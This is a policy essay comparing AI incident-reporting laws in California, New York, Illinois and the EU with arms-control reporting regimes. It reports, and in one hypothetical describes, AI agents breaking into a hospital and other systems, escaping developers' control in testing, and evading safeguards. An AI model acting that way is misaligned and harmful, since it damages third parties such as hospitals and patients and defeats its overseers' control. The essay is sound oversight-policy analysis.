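Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into a Chengdu hospital's booking system, and the system fails. Two days later, Chinese engineers trace the activity to the United States, and an official in Beijing uses the channel to ask about it. The official on duty in Washington checks with colleagues, finds nothing and truthfully replies that the US government knows of no incident. Nine days after the break-in, the company realises its agent was responsible and calls the government. American officials then have to tell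 Beijing that their earlier answer was wrong, and Chinese officials have to decide whether to believe it was an honest mistake.

Even so, a channel with this weakness is probably better than none, because the official in Beijing at least has someone to ask. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that the dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure. It resembles the Cold War hotlines more closely than the BWC's yearly forms do. McGuire also thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate.

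## Laws that require AI safety reports

California and the European Union require the largest developers to report serious AI incidents to officials, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. These laws also cover safety frameworks and model documentation, so they legally require much of what companies had promised voluntarily.

The public has learned little from these laws so far. California's incident rule didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of 2026. More than 30 companies had not published a summary that EU law requires, and no authority seems to have fined anyone under an AI safety law by early December 2026. The most revealing figure, that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, came out because California's attorney general investigated and then sued the company.

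### California's law

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a frontier model, which it defines as a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the model's release. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that this report can be part of a system card and must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and any involvement by outsiders. Google's three-week delay in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro card would probably break the deadline for model reports today.

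Under SB 53, each company decides what its framework says. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune. But a company that breaks its own rules now breaks the law, and the penalty can reach $1 million per violation. The Seoul pledge had no such penalty. A company can still rewrite its framework to promise less, however.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists among these incidents harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model when this causes death or bodily injury. Under the law, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more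 than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards, though the law counts this only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The public can read the frameworks and the model reports, but the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Officials may pass the incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Every three months, large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. This duty probably best fits the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out ran mainly on an unreleased model. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't see what any company wrote.

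### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. CIO Dive notes that this period begins when the developer learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report later than one that notices immediately.

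A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's. The attorney general can sue developers, but private citizens can't sue under the Act, according to the insurance and risk publisher IRMI. A hospital attacked by an AI agent, for example, couldn't use the Act to claim damages.

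Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins. The duty to publish a framework also begins in 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law covers any developer whose models people in the state can use, including companies that have never signed a pledge.

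| Law | Takes effect | Time to report an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, audits a year later | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, AI Act | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

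The Illinois deadline is less certain than the rest because its source, Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, described the bill before the governor signed it.

For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, a fine of 3 per cent of turnover is $300 million, which is 300 times the most California can charge for one violation. A fine of $1 million is small for a frontier developer, so the American laws probably rely more on the embarrassment of a court case than on the money.

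### Europe's law and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to prepare technical documentation, give information about the models to companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

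The Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the EU published in July 2025, sets out how to do all this. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the Code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance that doesn't exempt anyone from the law. A company that refuses to sign must still assess its risks and report incidents, and must convince the AI Office in some other way that it has done so.

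OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code. In July 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta's refusal may matter less than it seems, because the company had already published a safety framework and the AI Office can ask it the same questions as any other developer.

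Mistral, by contrast, signed the Code but never published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. This may be consistent with the Code, under which developers send their frameworks to the AI Office and publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral may therefore have given officials a document that the public has never seen. Unlike the BWC's support unit, the AI Office is allowed to judge what it receives.

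The Code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

### One incident under different rules

Suppose a medical wholesaler in Lyon uses an American company's AI agent to manage its orders. On 1 March 2027, the agent tries to clear a backlog by breaking into a hospital's stock system, where it changes the listed strength of a heart drug. A patient receives twice the correct dose and falls seriously ill, but recovers. The hospital corrects the record that afternoon and blames a clerk. On 5 March, the developer discovers the break-in from its logs. The developer has more than $500 million in revenue, sells its model in Europe, and has signed the whole Code.

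| Rules | Who must be told | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 10 March |
| California, SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | 20 March |
| No law | Nobody | None |

California's rule applies because the developer lost control of the agent and somebody was hurt. If the wrong strength had still been in the system on 5 March, the developer would have had 24 hours instead of 15 days. In Europe, the break-in itself starts the five-day period. A developer that had not signed the Code would have only the Act's vaguer wording to follow and could argue for a later date.

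Without a law, the developer could tell the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, call the hospital, or fix the fault and tell no one. Even under the two laws, its report would go to officials. The hospital would learn that its clerk was innocent only if those officials told it, another law required disclosure to it, or the developer chose to tell it.

If a nurse noticed the wrong strength before anyone took the drug, SB 53 would probably not require a report, because nobody was injured, even though the agent did the same thing. The European deadline would still be 10 March. If the agent had instead escaped from a test of an unreleased model, the European duty to report would also be open to dispute, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

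### What California has found out

In July 2026, California faced a case much like the nurse's. State officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, blames Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing his earlier, broader bill. A law that requires reports only after an injury will miss many of the events from which other developers could learn the most.

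There seems to be no public count yet of the incidents that developers have reported under SB 53, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish an anonymised summary until 2027. There also seems to be no official list of the companies that the law covers, so nobody can calculate its coverage as they can for the BWC.

There is more evidence about the frameworks. OpenAI published the one that SB 53 requires, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026, more than four months after the law took effect. Its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, was already in place. In the new framework, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and place it in one of three tiers for each risk.

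The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then broke the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing tiers for any of them. It assessed the last two under its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says the framework contains no assessment for loss of control, the problem that had occurred in July. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies.

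The allegation looks strong as a criticism of OpenAI's reporting, since anyone can compare the framework with the system cards. It's weaker as proof of a violation, because OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, and no court or regulator has ruled on whether that would be enough. Still, the case shows an advantage of the law, since a nonprofit could check a company's conduct against a text that binds the company.

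Attorney General Rob Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. The lawsuit relies on laws much older than SB 53, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. It asks for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation proven at trial.

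The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint also says the company had made only 27 of these incidents public. If both figures are right, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed at most a third of the incidents it knew about.

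No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent doesn't mean it attacked anyone. Many of the unpublished cases may be trivial. But the state says it can't find out, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the lawsuit appears to single it out over something every major laboratory has found.

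### What the European Commission has done since August

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can test models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In an extreme case it could have a model withdrawn or recalled.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which may be when the Commission made them public. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in Europe, so he is likely to know when the requests arrived.

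One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. The other, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* gives "more than 30" as the total for both sets, so the number of companies without a summary may be somewhat lower.

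Even so, a large group of companies had apparently not met the basic duty to publish a summary a year after that duty took effect. Some may have a valid reason, because the Act gives developers of older models extra time. The Commission has not named the companies or said how many others published a summary, so the compliance rate is unknown. The White House Accord does not cover Chinese companies, but the Commission's requests reached some, according to Arab 48.

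The EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins after it judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October. The law has a clear benefit here, because the Commission can fine a developer that sends the AI Office an incorrect or misleading answer, whereas a state can ignore questions about its BWC report.

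Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The companies can cite its exemption for research and testing, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her reading makes more sense as policy, since an agent that escapes from a laboratory can do as much damage as one sold to a customer. However, a court may give more weight to the wording of the exemption.

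By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies. Its requests can lead to formal proceedings, but none seem to have followed by the time Mätzler's article appeared on 2 December. The Commission has also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test models itself, which would eventually let it check a developer's claims without relying on the developer's own tests. It has not published a count of the serious incidents reported to it.

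### The case against compulsion

The most common objection to these laws is their cost. OpenAI said in August that tighter security for training and testing its models had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays". It nevertheless asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before, by requiring monitoring of models during development and stronger cybersecurity. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who suspects that such rules would also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller rivals would find them harder to afford.

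That suspicion is reasonable, but it applies more to the new security rules OpenAI wants than to reporting. Describing a test costs far less than building a secure laboratory to run it in, and companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from most of the state laws' requirements.

Companies also dislike having to follow a different law in each state, and the Trump administration would prefer a single federal law. But the three state laws are fairly similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that they share definitions, thresholds and structure. Their incident deadlines differ, which is a nuisance, but a company can comply with all of them by meeting the shortest.

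Vague duties are a more serious problem. When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that doesn't know what a law requires may hire lawyers to produce long, careful documents from which readers learn very little.

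Audits could make this worse if they only confirm that the paperwork exists. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that there are no qualified auditors yet, and no agreed audit method or standard of evidence. Tech Jack Solutions, which relays the argument, considers it a legitimate concern. Illinois has given companies until 2028, which may be enough time to train auditors but is less likely to be enough to agree on what they should count as safe. Audits are still worth keeping, because outside checks can find gaps in compulsory reports, as the OPCW's inspections do.

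The hardest objection to answer is that requiring reports can discourage companies from looking for problems. Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. A company that promises detailed risk tiers in its framework also gives critics more specific commitments to hold it to than one that promises to "consider" risks. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 lost agents is now evidence against it in court, which may discourage other companies from making similar admissions.

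A law can reduce this problem by requiring companies to look for incidents. The EU requires developers of the riskiest models to test them and keep track of incidents, and the monitoring rule that OpenAI proposed would do something similar in California. Whistleblower protections also help, because an engineer who sees a suspicious log can tell the authorities if the company prefers not to know. A state could also impose a heavier penalty on a company that discovers an incident late because of poor monitoring than on one that reports the same incident promptly.

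Voluntary reporting has the same flaw, and if a company has only made a promise, nobody can order it to open its logs. Legal powers have not yet made OpenAI answer all of California's questions, but they did produce the figure of 80, which the public probably would not have known otherwise.

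## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

The reporting schemes differ widely in what happens when a party doesn't report. Nobody can sue a government that sends no report under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), whereas California could sue OpenAI over its answers. The table below lists these consequences alongside the five measures. "No data" means that nobody seems to have published a figure.

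| Scheme | Coverage | Timeliness | Completeness | Access | Use | If nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC reports | 60% (2024) | 36% (2025) | Known omissions, no checks | About a third public | 7% of surveyed officials read them regularly | Nothing |
| Chemical industry declarations | Nearly all states with known plants | About 75% of those sent (2025) | Inspectors wanted additions after 108 of 200 visits | Restricted | OPCW compares and inspects | Reminder, listing as late |
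| Resolution 1540 | 96% first report, 64% further information | No data | No data | No data | A committee reviews them | Nothing |
| Seoul safety frameworks | 60% | About 50% | Median score 18% | Public | Nonprofits grade them | Criticism |
| Model documentation | 16 of 16 companies on capabilities, 5 of 16 on safety tests | No overall rate, one card three weeks late | Average score 41 of 100 | Public | Researchers grade it | Criticism |
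| Hiroshima questionnaire | 25 organisations in the first round, total unknown | No data | Answers unchecked | Public | OECD analyses it | Nothing |
| Frontier Model Forum | All 6 members signed, number sharing unknown | No data | No data | Members only | No data | No data |
| OpenAI's agent incidents | At most a third public, if California is right | 9 and 84 days to tell two victims | First statement incomplete | Partly public | State investigation | Criticism, then a lawsuit |
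| California's incident reports | No data | No data | No data | Officials only | State office receives them | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Roughly 30 companies lacked a required summary, total unknown | No data | No data | Summaries public, incident reports not | AI Office questions developers | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Gaps in the published data may make some schemes look better than they are. The BWC's poor reporting figures are known partly because its support unit counts the reports and publishes the result, while the Frontier Model Forum has published no figures. The two 60 per cent figures also measure different things, since states owe a report every year and companies owed a framework only once.

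A scheme could do well on every measure and still fail because its limits are too loose. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the international whaling treaty, whose members kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. An AI developer could likewise publish a complete framework on time, follow it exactly and still release a dangerous model because it had set its thresholds too high.

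### Five predictions

The treaty record suggests five predictions about voluntary reporting on AI. Each is useful only if some evidence could count against it.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Many sign up, but fewer do the costly or repeated work | Most signatories keep every part of the promise, or report again |
| Reports come late where lateness has no consequence | Nearly everyone meets a deadline that carries no penalty |
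| Reporters leave out the most sensitive items | The gaps are mostly in items that are harmless but laborious |
| Those with the most to hide send false reports | Outside checks keep confirming what suspected offenders report |
| Few people read the reports unless it is their job | People whom nobody appointed read them regularly |

Anyone writing these predictions in 2026 already knows much of what AI companies have done, so a correct prediction deserves less credit than it would have in 2023.

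The evidence so far supports the prediction that follow-up would be weak. Twenty companies signed the Seoul pledge, twelve published a framework, and only about five of those have revised theirs. The Midas Project found in 2025 that most of the original signatories had not met every part of the pledge. The share of companies that prepared their own report for the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 74 to 30 per cent in a year. But the number of states submitting BWC reports rose from 17 to 113 over the decades, so the companies' poor start doesn't rule out later improvement. The OECD's next review will be a better test, because it should show how many of the first 25 organisations answered the Hiroshima questionnaire again.

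Lateness is less predictable. About half of the Seoul signatories met their deadline although they faced no penalty, compared with the 36 per cent of BWC parties that reported on time in 2025. A summit, a fixed date and a public list of names probably helped. OpenAI had no fixed date for telling Australia about its agent, and took 84 days. In Europe, dozens of companies had failed to meet a legal duty for a year, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone during that year. The AI cases therefore suggest that companies are often late when they face no penalty, but don't yet show that fines would make companies punctual.

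The evidence is strongest for the prediction about sensitive items. Companies publish tests of their models' risks far less often than tests of what the models can do. The effort of reporting doesn't explain some of the other gaps. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft as its computing provider, which took only one line, and Meta didn't disclose how many chips it had used for Llama 4, which would have taken one number.

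However, governments and companies are sensitive about different things. AI companies advertise what their models can do, whereas someone extrapolating directly from the BWC would have expected them to conceal it.

There seems to be no proven case of a developer knowingly publishing a false safety report. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Soviet Union's false reports were exposed only after people defected, and inspectors found Syria's hidden munitions only after its government fell. System cards are also hard to check. Shoker and colleagues point out that they often describe the base model, the version before the developer trains it further for public use. An outsider who repeats a test on the public version may get a different result even if the developer reported its own results honestly.

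The prediction about readers is wrong for AI companies' public documents. Researchers have scored all twelve frameworks, and the Midas Project has checked OpenAI's system cards against OpenAI's own framework, though neither had an official duty to do so. The companies are famous and there are few documents, so a small nonprofit can read them all. Volunteers have less reason to read Convention reports about laboratory floor space in dozens of countries, and they can't access most of them. The prediction may still hold for the Forum's private channel, but outsiders can't check.

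### Where companies differ from states

The biggest difference is that a legislature can bind a company that objects, whereas a state can be legally bound only with its own consent, which Chayes and Chayes describe as the most basic principle of international law. This is why one government could end the talks on verifying the BWC in 2001. OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53, but the law still applies to the company. Shearer and colleagues report that some experts think the low value of the early BWC reports encouraged governments to negotiate mandatory measures. Weak promises on AI may have had a similar effect on lawmakers, who made several of those promises law within about two years of the Seoul summit.

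Companies also have less excuse than governments for not reporting. Chayes and Chayes compare a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests with a treaty to reduce sulphur dioxide. A government can comply with the first simply by not testing, but to comply with the second it needs laws, inspectors and money to change how power companies and drivers behave. A BWC report is closer to the pollution case, because one official must collect facts from several ministries and perhaps from private vaccine plants. A developer writing a system card describes its own product, using its own staff and test results.

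Incidents are an exception, since even a rich company can't report a break-in that its monitoring missed. OpenAI may not have noticed its agent in the Australian health portal for weeks. If so, it lacked the capacity to detect the incident sooner, but it could afford to fix that. Small developers could more credibly say they need help.

Because there are so few frontier developers, each one that doesn't report also lowers coverage more. One more silent company among the nine leading developers in the Future of Life Institute's index lowers coverage by 11 percentage points, while one more silent government among 189 states lowers it by half a point. More importantly, average coverage could look high even when the most important report is missing. The world loses very little information about the danger of biological weapons when Nauru doesn't report, but a missing report on one of the most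 capable AI models could leave a large part of the danger from AI undescribed.

Companies face pressure from competitors, courts, investors and the press, only some of which favours openness. Google confirmed its agents' intrusions after a press report, and IBM's business customers probably gave it a reason to disclose how it built its model. But copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and investors may not welcome an announcement that an agent has broken into a hospital. A company that admits to such a break-in may also have to compensate the hospital, whereas a government that admits to an old weapons project risks a diplomatic quarrel. Companies will therefore probably be more guarded than states about anything that could appear in a lawsuit.

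A yearly form is also too slow for AI. Between May and September 2026, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. A report on the BWC's timetable would describe all three the following April, when customers might already have switched to other models. Deadlines for AI work better when they are tied to events such as a model's release or the discovery of an incident.

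The questions need to change quickly as well. The BWC's forms have barely changed since 1991, but Chayes and Chayes note that many treaties put technical matters in an annex, which members can change by a vote without renegotiating the whole agreement. An AI reporting scheme could treat its list of required tests the same way.

Finally, the BWC's reports support a ban, so a diplomat who reads one knows what would be alarming, even if it rarely appears on the form. No comparable ban applies to AI models in general, and the Seoul companies set their own thresholds. The reader of a system card therefore has to judge both whether the company described the risk accurately and whether anyone should accept that risk.

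### Earlier lessons for AI

Other writers have drawn lessons for AI from arms control, but they have made little use of the BWC's reporting record. Wasil and colleagues studied five security arrangements and concluded that an international agreement on AI would need robust inspection and monitoring. They blamed the BWC's failure to detect the Soviet programme on its lack of verification and its reliance on states' own reports. They are right about cheating, but most of the states that miss a year's report are probably not hiding weapons. Inspections would do little to help when a report is missing because the official preparing it can't get a reply from the health ministry.

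Other cases show the limits of inspection. Iran began a secret nuclear programme although the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had the power to inspect its facilities, and an Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002. Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022. An AI agreement with inspectors would still need informants, and an unrelated dispute could halt its inspections.

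The Wassenaar Arrangement is more relevant to voluntary sharing between AI companies. Since 1996, its member states have exchanged information on exports of weapons and of technology with military uses. The arrangement has no inspectors, and each government decides for itself how to apply the agreed control lists. Russia has blocked updates to the lists, and the other members can't easily remove it because they decide by consensus and have no formal procedure for expulsion. Some observers suspect that Russia values its membership as a way to gather intelligence. AI companies that share information with rivals through the Frontier Model Forum run a similar risk.

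Shoker and colleagues were more hopeful about voluntary measures, and their examples came largely from military diplomacy, such as hotlines and observers at exercises. They recognised that these measures can also fail. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, China's military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary. The new channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents will depend just as much on officials being willing to answer.

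The workshop's participants did not settle what counts as an incident, why anyone would share incident reports, or how to ensure that the reports are accurate. The BWC's parties have struggled with similar problems for nearly four decades. The participants suggested offering access to shared data and testing facilities to states that accept monitoring, but doubted that this would attract the United States or China, which already have plenty of data.

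Two groups at the same workshop called the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI" potentially problematic. The proceedings offer some support for that view, describing AI as a general-purpose "enabling technology" with many uses outside the military and noting that software spreads easily, so controls on computer chips can't prevent all misuse. Inspectors can count missiles but not downloaded copies of a model. This is a serious objection to copying nuclear inspections but a weaker one to learning from the BWC, which also deals with knowledge and equipment that have mostly peaceful uses, and which has never had inspectors.

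The BWC is a well-known example of weak reporting, so a critic could plausibly object to choosing it as the comparison. American aviation, where pilots voluntarily report their own mistakes through a confidential scheme at NASA, might suggest a much better future for AI. But AI developers have no equivalent scheme, and until they do, the BWC is probably the closer comparison for what companies will voluntarily reveal about their failures. Aviation is the better model for anyone designing a new system.

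### What silence reveals

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why silence can be damaging when people can prove what they say. Suppose every hotel in a city has an official hygiene score from 1 to 10, with equal numbers at each score. A hotel may display its score or keep it private, but can't display a false one.

If no hotel displays its score, guests assume an average of 5.5, so every hotel with a 6 or more gains by displaying its score. The remaining hotels have scores from 1 to 5, so guests lower their estimate to 3. Hotels with a 4 or 5 then gain by displaying theirs, and the estimate falls to 2. Hotels with a 3 follow, and then those with a 2. Only the hotels with a 1 still don't display a score, and guests can infer what it is.

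This reasoning holds only if the scores are true and easy to display, every hotel has one, and guests notice when it's missing. The BWC's reports meet none of these conditions. Nobody verifies them, they can take weeks to prepare, a government may never have collected the facts, and few officials read what others send. AI companies come closer, because they have test results for their own models and an audience that notices a missing system card. But outsiders struggle to verify those results, and a company may have a real trade secret to protect, so a company with no bad results to hide may also stay silent.

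How much a reader can infer from a party's silence depends on how many innocent parties are also silent. Suppose a city asks 1,000 hotels to test their water for legionella, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia, and to publish the result. Fifty hotels, or 5 per cent, have it in their pipes. Thirty of these publish nothing, and the other 20 publish a result from a tap that happens to be clean.

Of the 950 hotels with clean pipes, 380 (40 per cent) also publish nothing, mostly because the manager is busy or has never seen the letter. That makes 410 hotels that publish nothing, of which 30 have legionella. A guest who learns that a hotel publishes nothing should raise their estimate of the chance of a problem from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify changing a booking.

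The next year, the city shortens the form to one page and sends a technician to any hotel that asks. Now only 95 of the clean hotels (10 per cent) are silent. The hotels with legionella are no more honest than before, and 30 of them are still silent, but they now make up 24 per cent of the 125 silent hotels. Silence has therefore become a good reason to send an inspector.

In general, if *p* is the share with a hidden problem, *g* the share of those who are silent, and *i* the share of the innocent who are silent, then the probability that a silent party has a problem is:

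*pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*i*)

If *g* and *i* are equal, we learn nothing from silence. Silence can even be reassuring. If only five of the 50 hotels with legionella were silent, along with 380 clean ones, the probability that a silent hotel had legionella would fall to about 1 per cent. The same may sometimes be true under the BWC, because a government with a secret programme has a reason to send a tidy report, as the Soviet Union did every year.

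A clean published result doesn't prove that a hotel is safe either. In the second year, 20 of the 875 hotels that publish one have legionella, so a guest at one of them still has about a 2 per cent chance of being in a contaminated hotel.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for states or AI companies. But 40 per cent of the BWC's parties submitted no report in 2024, so a missing report is probably weak evidence of anything. The same share of Seoul signatories published no framework. Some of them may have no frontier model and so nothing to report. If they could tick a box to say so, silence from the rest would be much stronger evidence.

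### Management and enforcement

Scholars of international agreements disagree about why states break them. Chayes and Chayes defend the "management" account, which holds that governments generally try to do what they agreed to because they negotiated the treaty to suit their interests, their officials follow rules by habit, and reconsidering every obligation would take too much time. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can prove this, and treat it as a useful assumption. They attribute most breaches to vague wording, a lack of capacity, and the time it takes to change a society or an economy. In their view, a treaty needs an "acceptable" level of compliance, and sanctions are too costly and uncertain to be the usual way to achieve it.

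The BWC's reporting record fits this account fairly well. The parties still disagree about what "politically binding" means. Roughly half of the officials surveyed wanted help with the forms, and the first report is the hardest.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, defend the "enforcement" account. They accept that states usually comply, but argue that this is because most treaties ask for little more than states would have done anyway. They illustrate this with a school board member who favours cuts to music. Orchestras in her district now hold 75 per cent fewer rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, and counts about as many mistakes in both districts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

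"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" defines a treaty's "depth" as the distance between what it requires and what a state would otherwise do, and uses a model of two trading countries to show why depth matters. Each country has a tariff of 100 per cent, and both agree to reduce it. If one cheats, the other punishes it by going back to the old tariff. A punishment lasting two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent reduction. As the agreed reduction grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment must last longer. With the values used in the paper, even a permanent punishment can't sustain a reduction of more than about 37 per cent.

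Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise to publish one required nothing new of them. Anthropic's promise to pause development demanded much more, because keeping it could have meant falling behind its rivals, and the company dropped it in 2026. Counting only published frameworks therefore doesn't show whether companies will keep promises that are hard to keep.

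Neither incapacity nor temptation explains why Monaco had never sent a BWC report as of 2021, since it is rich and would probably have little to put in one. Indifference may be a bigger problem than either for promises that require little and get no public attention.

The two accounts also differ over vague wording. The management school holds that it mostly causes honest disagreement, but Chayes and Chayes describe a case that supports the other side. A missile defence treaty allowed the Soviet Union to build certain radars only on the edge of the country. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres inside the border, and the United States didn't react. It then built another about 700 kilometres inside, and some observers thought the earlier silence had encouraged it. OpenAI's decision that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", and so needed no system card, may have been sincere.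 But if nobody objects to such a decision, the next company can apply the exemption to a more powerful model.

Private rules create a similar problem. In the 1980s, a legal unit in the American defence department checked each missile-defence test against detailed rules for complying with the same treaty. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were classified and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on that basis. A developer that privately finds that it has followed its own framework is asking the public for similar trust.

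### The remedies each account implies

The management school's natural remedy is help. Large developers don't need money, but they could use clearer definitions and fewer overlapping forms. Several people told Shearer and colleagues about "reporting fatigue", which arises because the same few officials often have to report on biology to the BWC, the Resolution 1540 committee and the World Health Organization. AI developers now face the Hiroshima questionnaire, state laws and the EU's rules. One shared set of answers could serve most of these, and would give small developers less reason not to report.

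Cross-checks suit both accounts because they catch honest mistakes as well as lies. Under the chemical weapons treaty, exporters' figures are compared with importers', and an AI regulator could compare a developer's account of an incident with the victim's records. Smith and colleagues suggest that governments use shared electronic ledgers to show when someone created or changed a record. Developers could use the same technology to show when they discovered an incident, which is often when a legal deadline starts. A ledger can't show that a record was true when someone entered it, or reveal an incident that nobody entered.

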